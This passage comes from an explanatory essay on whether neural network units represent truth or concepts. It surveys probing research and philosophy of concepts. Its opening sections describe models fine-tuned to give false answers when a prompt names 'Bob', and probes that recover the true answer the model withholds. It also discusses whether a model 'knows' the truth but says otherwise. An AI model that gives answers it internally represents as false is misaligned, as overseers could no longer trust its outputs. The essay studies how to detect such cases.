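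The results behind these averages vary a good deal. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for reviews and hemispheres but only 40% for a set of science questions. For regional capitals and one other set, the models barely learned the false answers, so there was almost no gap to recover and their percentages mean little.

In the opposite test, the researchers trained probes to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts. The probes didn't follow the models' output there, which suggests that the models also worked out Bob's answer when they were about to give Alice's. If so, the truth had no special status inside these networks, which computed both answers to each question and gave the one that matched the name.

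### Why the middle layers did better

Probes on the middle layers transferred best. Early layers contained little information about the answer, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. They could identify this layer from the training prompts alone, without knowing how the probe would perform on Bob's prompts.

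The later layers still contained information about the true answers. A probe trained on the true answers in Bob's own prompts reached a ranking score of 0.862 on the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The difficulty was finding the right direction from Alice's prompts alone.

For example, suppose a late layer has one neuron for the truth and one for the coming answer, each with activity 1 for yes and −1 for no. In Alice's prompts the activity is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them would naturally give both neurons equal weight. When Bob's answer is false, the activity is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the two contributions cancel, and the probe does no better than chance. If the answer neuron's activity varied more than the truth neuron's, the probe's output would match the false answer. This problem would not arise in an earlier layer that represented the truth but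 not yet the answer.

Even a good probe of this kind may read a direction that the model hardly uses, as happened with the belief states that Emneby and colleagues studied. Mallen and colleagues tested several types of probe. The simplest takes the difference between the average activity for true statements and for false ones, and its directions influenced the output far more than those from ordinary logistic regression.

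### Looking for truth without labels

All these probes learned from true answers, which may not be available for questions that people can't answer themselves. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs almost no labels, called Contrast Consistent Search. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no", and looks for a probe whose probabilities of truth for the two versions, p₁ and p₂, make this quantity as small as possible:

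(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part rules out the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything.

Truth makes the quantity zero, but so does any property that exactly one version of each question has. "Bob would agree with this" is one such property, since Bob agrees with either the yes or the no, and "the model is about to say this" is another. The method can single out truth from these properties only if truth happens to be easier to find in the activity. It also needs some labels to determine which end of its direction means "true". Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Roger that some probes with random weights scored well once labels were used to choose that end.

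The results with the Bob models were mixed. On the harder test, the method recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's, as intended. In one model, Mistral 7B, recovery also fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in many different templates, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. In its favour, the method rarely produced a probe that matched the model's output on Bob's false answers.

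### Mismatches in models that nobody trained to err

Probes are sometimes more accurate than a model's own answers, even when the model wasn't trained to give wrong ones. Some researchers had taken this to mean that the model "knows" the truth and says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for GPT-J. The last column shows the results from a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

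| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

If the probe detected a truth that the model represented but did not use in its output, the probe should often be confidently right when the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe had low confidence. A probe that gives the true answer a probability of 55% counts as right, but this is weak evidence that the model represents the truth.

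In other cases the probe and the model were each better on different questions, so combining them helped. If the probe gives the true answer a probability of 0.45 and the model gives it 0.9, the probe alone is wrong, but their average, 0.675, is right. Liu and colleagues conclude that most mismatches come from different prediction pathways rather than an intention to give a false answer.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the models answered without any. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on true answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

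These results complicate any claim that a truth unit is wrong. The GPT-J probe misclassified 29% of the CREAK claims. Some of these errors may be misrepresentations, in which the network's state for "true" was active for a false claim. Others may have occurred because the probe learned a slightly wrong direction. Only the first kind are the network's own errors, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

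Both studies are now three years old, and the largest model in either had 12 billion weights. In the Bob experiments, probes recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models, so such probes may work better in larger models. In a newer example, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports probes that distinguish true answers on TruthfulQA where the output doesn't.

### What training on false answers from the start would add

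The Bob models show that a direction can follow the truth while the output follows something else. They don't show that training towards false answers produces such a direction, because two other things could have produced it. The models had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, where it helps to know which hemisphere a city is in, and the new training still rewarded true answers in prompts with "Alice". On Shea's account, the Alice prompts are enough to settle what the direction is about, because there it is used to produce true answers, and we can hold it to the same standard when the name is Bob.

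The new training was also light, and in most of the experiments it adjusted the weights only through a small set of added numbers. When all the weights could change, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on the harder test, down from 76%. The drop is modest, but it is in the direction we would expect if some of the truth was left over from before the new training.

A more demanding experiment would train a network from random weights and reward only Bob's answers. The result should depend on Bob's false rule. To answer as Bob does about 347 + 285, the network must accept 732, the true sum (632) with its first digit raised by one. It probably could not do this for new sums without working out most of the true sum. A unit for the true sum could therefore develop even if training never rewarded a true answer.

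Bob's rule about hemispheres depends only on longitude. If the network received a city's coordinates as input, a probe might still read the latitude from an inner layer, but it could well do the same with an untrained network.

Networks trained on a mix of true and false answers are an intermediate case. Du and colleagues, and Liu and Lu, recovered the true answers from inside such networks, but computing those answers helped the networks match the true part of their training data. In an experiment with only false answers, computing the true ones would help only as an intermediate step.

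On Shea's account, the unit for 632 would represent the true sum, because its correlation with that sum directly explains how the network arrives at 732. The network would resemble Yetman's traveller, who holds the map the wrong way round and goes wrong so reliably only because the map is accurate. A direction for latitude in the other network would not explain its answers, so Shea's account would give no grounds for saying that it represents latitude, even if a probe could read latitude from it accurately.

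## What a concept requires beyond a correct label

A unit can represent the right property, and even be capable of error about it, but still only sort things. In the network trained on mislabelled squares, unit A is active for squares and inactive for circles, but its only effect is to make the answer "square" more likely. Many philosophers would call this a label rather than a concept, though they disagree about what is missing.

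### Labels and descriptions

In 1958, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished describing an object from merely labeling it. He wrote that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications", so a word with no implications is only a label.

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, illustrates the point with a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner tests it and learns that speakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey and that microphones and dogs are not. The owner could then apply the word without error and still not know what they had learned about cats, because nothing follows from being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until we learn that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "sort further", at which point the same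 stickers on the same boxes describe them.

Brandom's parrot has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that they can't be green all over. The argument that it lacks the concept goes as follows:

1. Applying a concept to a thing means describing it, not just labelling it.
2. A response describes a thing only if whoever gives it can draw conclusions from it, about the thing or about what to do.
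3. The parrot can't draw any conclusions from "That's red".
4. So the parrot doesn't apply the concept of red.

This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so a more accurate parrot would be no closer to having a concept. Brandom adds that it makes no difference whether a response is learned or innate. Learning to respond to complicated combinations of features, which he calls mastering compound labels, doesn't help either. By this standard, an image classifier whose later layers combine edges into corners and corners into squares has a compound label for squares.

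The conclusions a network draws from a unit can also distinguish contents that the unit's activity alone can't. Following Michael Dummett, Brandom separates the circumstances in which a statement is appropriate from its consequences. "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" can be appropriate in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning won't strike the speaker dead on the spot. If the annotators make no mistakes, "this is a square" and "the annotators would call this a square" are also appropriate in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that the shape has four equal sides. If a network used a unit to work out the lengths of sides, that would be evidence that the unit represents squares rather than the annotators' label, which no record of its activity on correctly labelled pictures could provide.

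### Animals and infants

The usual objection is that this condition denies concepts to animals and infants, who can't say what follows from anything. Brandom is willing to let others count mere labels as a kind of concept, so that animals and infants have concepts, as do parts of brains or computer programs. He insists only that nobody credit mere labels with everything descriptive concepts can do.

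Some of Brandom's critics think animals do more than label, so the dispute isn't only about terminology. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, complains that philosophers often dismiss the abilities of talking animals as mimicry, and names Brandom as the clearest example. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* argues that if concepts required language, nobody could explain how a creature acquires them. It also cites crows and amazon parrots that succeed at relational matching. In this task, an animal sees two identical items and must then choose another identical pair, made up of different items, over a pair that doesn't match. No particular item signals the right choice, so the animal has to respond to sameness itself.

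As Brandom states it, the condition doesn't mention language, and practical conclusions count, such as throwing away a box. A monkey that climbs a tree when it sees a leopard might therefore meet the condition. But a thermostat might too, since its response to cold "leads to" switching on the heating. This is a difficulty because Brandom holds that thermostats understand their responses no better than parrots do.

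One difference between the thermostat and a person is that the thermostat's response always has the same effect. A person who notices the cold may turn on the heating, or close a window if they also notice that it is open. Brandom traces the condition to Frege, who defined the content of a judgement by what follows from it in combination with other judgements. The weaker conditions below mostly develop this idea of combination, and none of them requires language.

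### Recombination

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. If someone can think that an object a is F, they must also be able to think that a has any other property they have a concept of, and that any other object they can think about is F. A person who can think that a fire engine is red and that a pumpkin is round can also think that the fire engine is round, even if they would never believe it. An alarm panel with one light for "fire in the kitchen" and another for "burglar in the hall" does not meet the constraint, because no setting of the lights means "burglar in the kitchen".

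Language makes such recombination easy. *Talking Our Way To Systematicity* (Salje, 2019) discusses an argument that we think in a language-like format because language sets no limit on recombining words into new sentences.

The two layouts used earlier to explain the abstraction score show what recombination would look like inside a network. Suppose we know the activity for red squares, red circles and blue squares, and want to predict it for blue circles. We can start from the blue squares and add the step from red squares to red circles:

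blue circle = blue square + (red circle − red square)

In the flat square, this gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which is correct. With four orthogonal points, it gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), but the true activity is (0, 0, 0, 1). The orthogonal layout is like the alarm panel because its code for blue circles is unrelated to its codes for other blue things or other circles.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a network that at first failed to recombine and later succeeded. Its task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 110 and 5 give 2. The network, a small transformer, learned from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered almost all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the rest rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

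The later network could add any two numbers in its tiny domain, including pairs it had never received. This meets the spirit of Evans's constraint there, but Evans requires much more. Someone with a concept of 5 can also think that 5 is odd or less than 7, while the network could only add. Freeborn likewise sees no sign of a general grasp of arithmetic.

### Independence from the present stimulus

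Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, looks for a notion of concepts that could apply to animals. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to apply "threat" to two individuals, and two descriptions to one of them. This is recombination, though on a much smaller scale than Evans requires.

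Camp thinks recombination is not enough, and that a creature must also be able to use its representations when the things they stand for are absent. Many animals can do this, since they can represent food at a distant place and reach it by a route they have never taken. The cells in a frog's eye that respond to little black things don't meet this condition if they are active only when such a thing is in view. An image classifier with the flat layout meets only the recombination condition, because its codes for shape and colour combine freely but depend entirely on the picture it receives.

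Shea (2022) points out that people also use concepts to think through what to do when nothing prompts them, but that most research concerns categorisation, because participants in an experiment have to respond to some stimulus. Most of the evidence about units has the same bias, since researchers usually present a picture or a text and record which units are active.

Some networks come closer to Camp's condition. In 2018 Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures from random numbers. They found units whose activity matched the trees in its pictures, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. The units were active without a tree in the input, but the random numbers determined when they were active, so their independence is weak. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the step from a city to its state are a better example, because the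 state appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Quilty-Dunn denies that a concept must be independent of the stimulus. On this view, a concept is a representation of a certain kind, and having one does not in principle require any particular ability. Our perception of objects already uses concepts, and these develop before the ability to reason with them. If this is right, a failure to use a representation flexibly doesn't show that it isn't a concept. But then we need another way to tell which representations are of the right kind, and measuring activity and effects on the output, as researchers usually do in a network, won't be enough.

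### Alex and the minimal semantic net

Brandom's parrot is imaginary, but Irene Pepperberg spent years testing a real one, a grey parrot called Alex. Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, used her results to argue that a creature without language can have concepts. On their account, a creature with a concept of red must meet four conditions:

- It represents red in a stable way across many objects.
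- It can also represent other properties of the same objects, such as their shape.
- It can pick out the colour itself, without the colour having to stand out.
- It places red among the colours, and not, for example, among signals to stop.

The last condition requires a "minimal semantic net". To have a concept of red, a creature needs at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as square and round. Each colour must be able to combine with each shape, but an object can't be both colours or both shapes at once. The smallest net therefore covers exactly the four kinds of picture in the earlier example: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles.

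Pepperberg's tests suit these conditions well. She showed Alex pairs of objects and asked in what respect they were the same or different, such as colour or shape. For a red square and a blue square, the right answer is "colour" when the question is what's different and "shape" when the question is what's the same. A bird that had only linked sounds to sights couldn't give both answers for the same pair. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) reports that Alex also had to answer for objects he had never seen, including some in colours that were new to the test. Brandom's parrot would fail, because it has one response to red things and no way to answer a question about their shape.

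Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained to report both shape and colour, satisfies part of this account because its directions for the two properties are stable and combine freely. But it always reports both, so there is no evidence that it can select one. A network that received a question along with the picture could be tested as Alex was. Unit A's network can only answer "square" or "circle", so it would not meet even the requirement for a second kind of property.

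Newen and Bartels hold that we should attribute a net to a creature if doing so is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour, even without direct evidence of one inside it. In a trained network, researchers can also check directly whether the directions for different colours and shapes are related as they would be in such a net.

### Noticing one's own errors

Colin Allen (1999) proposed that an animal may reasonably be credited with a concept of X if it systematically distinguishes some Xs from other things, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and can learn from those mistakes to distinguish Xs better. Suppose a dog runs up to a stranger in its owner's coat, sniffs, and turns away, and from then on sniffs before greeting anyone in that coat. The dog meets these conditions for a concept of its owner. A frog that keeps snapping at inedible pellets does not meet them for a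 concept of food, because it isn't learning from its mistakes.

The condition requires that the animal be able to notice its mistakes, since a state can be wrong without the animal ever finding out. It also concerns what the animal takes itself to be responding to. If the dog were only responding to a familiar coat, it would have no mistake to notice.

During training, errors change a network's weights, but the comparison with the right answer comes from outside the network. In the squares case, that comparison uses the annotators' labels, so the network would "learn" from being right about the 40 dark circles. After training, it can't learn this way.

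A network may fail Allen's condition even if it contains the information needed to meet it. In the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to answer falsely for "Bob", probes could often recover the true answer while the model gave the false one. Allen's condition would require the model itself to use the mismatch between the true answer and its output. A language model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to do this, because it can check a step against an earlier one and correct it. Whether such a correction counts depends on whether the model detected the error or only learned that texts of this kind often contain corrections. The learning that Allen requires could happen within the conversation or through further training on the corrected text.

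### Extension and meaning

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses Frege's distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning. The extension of "cat" is all cats. The meaning of the concept includes its relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. People use the meaning to label pictures, but the network receives only the labelled pictures, which are a small part of the extension.

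Network dissection and concept activation vectors, two methods for finding concepts in networks, both identify a concept from a set of examples, and any such set fits many meanings. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an airplane. Network dissection can also choose only among the concepts in its collection, so even the best match may be poor. Räz recommends applying several methods to the same network and testing them on artificial data, which would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

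Räz nevertheless thinks networks learn something about meaning by picking up relations between concepts that nobody labelled. A network that sorts scenes can develop units for airplanes because they help it recognise both airfields and hangars, and one that sorts animals may use fur and paws to recognise both cats and dogs.

The connections in Räz's examples run in only one direction, however, from features such as fur to the label "cat". Those features are circumstances for applying the label. Brandom also requires the step from "cat" to its consequences, such as "has fur" when the fur is hidden. In a simple image classifier, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so an active unit for cats can't activate an earlier unit for fur. A later unit could in principle represent the conclusion, but training doesn't favor one unless it helps with the answer. In a picture generator,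 by contrast, units for trees affect which leaves and branches appear. Räz's examples therefore show that networks can connect concepts, but not that they can reason from a concept to what follows from it.

### Boge's functional concept proxies

Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks. It is something that plays all the causal roles of a concept in those tasks but fails to do so in some other task. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has such a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, and thinks networks are special because they develop proxies on their own. His argument that they have proxies and not concepts can be put like this:

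1. A concept is a fairly stable representation that can be enriched through links to other meaningful representations, and that we posit to explain what its owner can do.
2. Networks develop structures that do the work of concepts in some tasks.
3. In other tasks, these structures fail in ways that reveal missing links to other concepts, or links to things that mean nothing.
4. So these structures are proxies and not concepts.

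Boge also considers whether concepts require consciousness, but relies mainly on the argument from links. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

The first premise uses a modest account of concepts, close to Newen and Bartels's. Quilty-Dunn would reject it, but those who attribute concepts based on behaviour could accept it.

There is good evidence that networks develop such structures. Besides the units for trees, Boge describes SciNet, a network that predicted a pendulum's motion from its past positions. It had to compress the information it needed into three units. One varied with the damping strength, another with the spring constant, and the third was barely active.

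Boge's example from particle physics is weaker. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They then weighted the collisions so that every value of the particle's reconstructed mass was equally common. In one of two simulated theories, this reduced the network to guessing. In the other, they also had to remove information about the angles at which other particles scattered to get the same result. The network evidently relied on this information, but the researchers changed the data, not the units, so the experiment doesn't show that any unit represented mass. Boge assumes that such units could be found with some additional effort.

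### Which errors still count

The argument depends mostly on the claim about failures in other tasks, and part of the evidence for that claim is out of date. The network that generated trees also left greyish-violet smudges on some pictures. Boge argues that if it connects beds with smudges as readily as with bedrooms, it has only learned which pixels go together. But this system dates from 2018, and image generators have improved greatly since then. The example was also open to doubt at the time, because Bau and colleagues removed the smudges and improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused them. If those units could be switched off without harming the beds, the smudges may have been a fault in the drawing and not part of what the network represented as a bed.

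Boge also mentions the worry that the published examples of reasoning by PaLM, a 2022 language model, were cherry-picked from among many nonsensical ones. Language models have since become so much better at reasoning that this worry no longer supports the premise.

Other evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In the best-known case, noise too faint for people to see made GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, classify a panda as a gibbon. Later networks are far more accurate on ordinary pictures, but this doesn't guarantee they resist altered ones. In other studies Boge cites, training a network on one type of alteration gave little protection against another, and heavier simulated snow did not always hurt performance more than lighter snow. He compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive because of a little make-up.

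Buckner (2021) replies that the comparison with people is biased, partly because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't express doubt. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict which wrong label a network would give. Boge answers that these cases are only a subset of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the features behind such errors often generalise well to new data, so the network may be following a real pattern that people don't notice.

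These errors are also poor evidence for Boge's conclusion because mistaking a panda for a gibbon is an error in applying a label, and people who have a concept make such errors too. To support the conclusion, one would have to show failures in the links between concepts, such as classifying something as a panda but treating it as a plant. Adversarial examples provide little evidence about those links, even when a network misclassifies many of them.

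The best support for the argument is Boge's point that a network trained only to classify collisions lacks the links between mass and other concepts, such as "particle" and "decay". This doesn't depend on the network making errors, since a more accurate classifier of the same kind would lack those links too. But the point applies to narrowly trained networks, not to a language model, which deals with mass, particles and decay in many different texts.

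Boge argues that links will generally be missing because training minimises one fixed quantity and so can't produce concepts that are open to enrichment. This doesn't seem to follow, because one quantity can reward many abilities. A network that minimises its error in predicting text, for example, has to predict arithmetic, stories and instructions. Boge also expected that attributing concepts to networks would become much more defensible once they worked with several kinds of input together, such as text and images, as many now do. His conclusion is reasonable for the networks he examined, but whether it holds for current general-purpose models depends on experiments that test the links directly.

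### Crediting networks with concepts or understanding

Others judged even the older networks more favorably. Buckner (2018) argued that image networks succeed in so many areas because they model a distinctive kind of abstraction from experience, which he called transformational abstraction, and thereby form "conceptualizations" of categories. López-Rubio (2020) held that networks learn visual concepts spontaneously, as useful steps towards the final answer. Both views explain well how a unit can come to respond to the same thing in many different pictures. That supports the stability that Newen and Bartels require, but someone who accepts Brandom's condition could still say that the result is only a very good label.

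Freeborn avoids the word "concept" and asks what it takes to understand a property of some system. A network understands the property, on this account, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of part of the system.
- The model tracks the property without memorising examples.
- Stable rules connect the parts of the model to the parts of the system.
- The network can use the model to derive facts about the property.

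In one example, a small network learned to predict a number at each point in space, with the number being zero exactly on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Nothing in its training mentioned holes. The points where the trained network's output was zero also formed a surface with exactly one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property although it has no concept of a hole.

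This example is less convincing than the one about addition. To count the holes, Freeborn extracted the surface from the network and used the formula (2 − χ)/2, where χ is a number calculated from the surface. Here χ was 0, which gives one hole. The account requires the system itself to derive the property, and excludes analyses that only an investigator carries out. Freeborn sometimes treats the extraction as part of the system and sometimes as the investigator's tool. If it is the investigator's tool, the network has produced a surface with a hole but has derived nothing about holes.

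Freeborn calls the understanding of most networks "fractured", because it consists of many local regularities rather than a few general principles. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each useful for some sums. Freeborn leaves the wider question of what language models understand for separate treatment.

Fractured understanding makes it harder to attribute a concept to a model, because recombination requires the same representation to be available in each new case. The function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a model can have one representation of "antonym" for open-ended questions and another for multiple choice. Such a model may do well at both without having a single concept that it can apply in a third format.

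### What a unit can contribute

Most of these conditions apply to a whole system, and a unit can meet only a part of them.

| Condition | What the unit must do | What the rest of the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (Sellars, Brandom) | affect later states | represent the conclusions, and reach different ones when other facts differ |
| Generality (Evans) | keep its content in every combination | represent all the other objects and properties, and combine them with this one |
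| Recombination and independence (Camp) | keep its content, and be active when the thing is absent | activate the unit for a purpose, without the thing itself as a prompt |
| Minimal semantic net (Newen and Bartels) | respond to one property across many objects | represent contrasting properties of at least two kinds, and select between the kinds |
| Noticing errors (Allen) | distinguish some cases correctly | detect some of the mistakes and learn from them |
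| Extension (Räz) | be active for the right things | nothing more |

A unit alone can meet only the requirement about extension, which a correct label already satisfies. Quilty-Dunn's view may be no easier for a unit to meet. It requires no particular abilities, but whether a representation is the right kind may still depend on the structures it can enter into.

A unit's status can therefore change while its activity stays the same. A red sticker is a description in a house where people know it means "throw away", but only a label in a house where they don't. Similarly, engineers could leave unit A unchanged and add layers that use it to count corners or to predict what happens when someone cuts the shape along a diagonal. Unit A would still respond to the same pictures, but it would now be part of a system with at least the beginnings of a concept of a square.

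## Experiments on whether networks can use what they label

A network can label something correctly and still fail to use the label. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for language models that correctly report what someone believes but don't act accordingly: the model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not apply it unprompted, or it may have a representation that isn't connected to its choice of action. Only the first means that the model has no concept. Researchers can rarely distinguish the three from answers alone, so it matters whether they also looked inside the network.

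### Fodor's criteria as tests

This line of work goes back to 2022, when Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1998 criteria for concepts into tests computers can run. Fodor proposed that concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, are parts of thoughts and of one another, are often learned, and can be the same in different people. Lovering and Pavlick assumed that networks meet the learning criterion and wrote four tests for the rest.

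| Fodor's criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things, and people share them | Does the network's label follow the right visible features? | passed |
| Concepts are parts of one another | Does one detector for a part work in new combinations? | mostly passed |
| Concepts are parts of one another | Does removing one part leave the others intact? | mostly passed |
| Concepts are causes and effects | Does removing a part change the label accordingly? | failed |

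The pictures showed simple shapes, and each of 18 made-up words stood for one combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The researchers used five image networks, three pretrained on other images and two trained from scratch. A linear classifier on top of each network chose the word.

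The first test measured only behaviour. When the researchers changed one property of a picture at a time, the word changed as it should in about 98% of cases. They then made colour a misleading clue by giving each word its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. The three previously trained networks still got about 75% of the new pictures right, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

For the second test, the researchers trained a probe to detect layout using three words that differed only in layout, then tried it on pictures of other words. The probe was right about 75% of the time, and more often when it was trained on more words. If a layer had stored each of the 18 words along its own direction, the probe would have performed at chance, as a probe does on the four orthogonal points in a cross-condition test. The networks therefore stored more than the word they were about to output.

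In the third test, Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction for one property from the layer's activity. Probes could then no longer detect that property, but they usually still detected the other two with more than 75% accuracy.

The last test used the same removal but examined which word each network chose. A network without layout information should confuse "dax" with words for objects that differ from a dax only in layout, but still distinguish it from words for other shapes. All five networks failed this test, because the words they chose still matched the true layout far more often than chance. Removing more directions made the networks worse at every property, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

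Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the layer may hold a separate symbol for the whole combination, which the word classifier uses directly. But the removal may also have been incomplete. If the probe and the word classifier get layout information from different neurons, the removal could make the probe fail without changing the word, so the network would pass the third test and fail the fourth. The method could remove only linear information, and the reported results come from its first step. The researchers accept that they can't tell whether the flaw is in the representation or the removal.

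They also looked for signs of a causal link across layers. If the word depends on the three properties and a layer identifies each of them 90% of the time, with independent errors, the word should be right about 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The accuracies roughly followed this pattern in most of the networks, and the properties became readable before the words did. But on individual pictures, the probes and the word classifier mostly made different mistakes until the last layer. This is inconclusive too, because two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree.

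The failed test concerns directions in a layer and leaves open whether the network uses them. It is not evidence that the network lacks a concept of layout, which the second test suggests it represents fairly consistently. For the three previously trained networks, the failed test provides even less evidence about use, because the researchers added the word classifier themselves and kept each network's own weights fixed.

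### Similar tests on language models

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, ran related tests on eight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using questions about the direction, distance and borders of districts in England. In five of the models, a probe on the last layer identified almost perfectly which of the three a question was about. It was still right 80–83% of the time on new relation words, such as "east" and "west" after training on "north" and "south". This is an easy test of abstraction to pass, though, because the relation is written in the question, and much of what the probe reads may be copied from the input.

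The models' answers were much worse. The researchers paired questions with opposite answers, such as whether one district is east of another and whether it is west of that district. Qwen3-1.7B answered 49% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but got both questions in a pair right only 0.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It must therefore have given the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair.

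A model that gives a wrong answer about a little-known district may only lack knowledge of geography, but one that says the district is both east and west of another fails to use the fact that east and west exclude each other. That is the kind of implication Brandom requires. The contradiction could still come from a tendency to answer "yes" (or "no") to every question, and these models are small.

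### Defining a concept and applying it

People who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same inference holds for language models. They represent a way of interpreting a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is as small as possible and

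if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define the haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. If all human misunderstandings of haikus are like this, a correct definition is enough to show that a person understands them, which makes the definition a keystone. But a model might define the haiku correctly and still misjudge whether poems are haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with sham facades.

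"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The paper's definition doesn't support a claim this strong, because an exam would still work for a model with entirely different misunderstandings, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on some keystone question. The framework also treats a model's interpretation of a concept as a fixed function, f. A single slip is then enough to make f differ from the correct interpretation, f*, even though a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line still understands what a haiku is.

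The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They gave 224 definitions, of which 94.2% were correct. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
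|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate: write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the researchers doubled the error rate for classification, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. The post wrongly halves all three rates, since the researchers doubled only the first.

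A more serious objection in the post is that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they chose these examples for that purpose. They also tried stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

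### What the failures consist of

The averages combine very different results. On the generation task, the average failure rate across the seven models was 71% for game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. The game theory prompts often added conditions, such as a table of payoffs in which every number is different, so a model could understand the concept and still fail on the condition. One listed condition seems impossible, because it asks for a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice for either player, but in a symmetric game both players receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same strategy.

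The classification results vary just as much. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory, where the right answer follows from a definition, and 41% of those about psychological biases. The bias examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the models' errors on these posts may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

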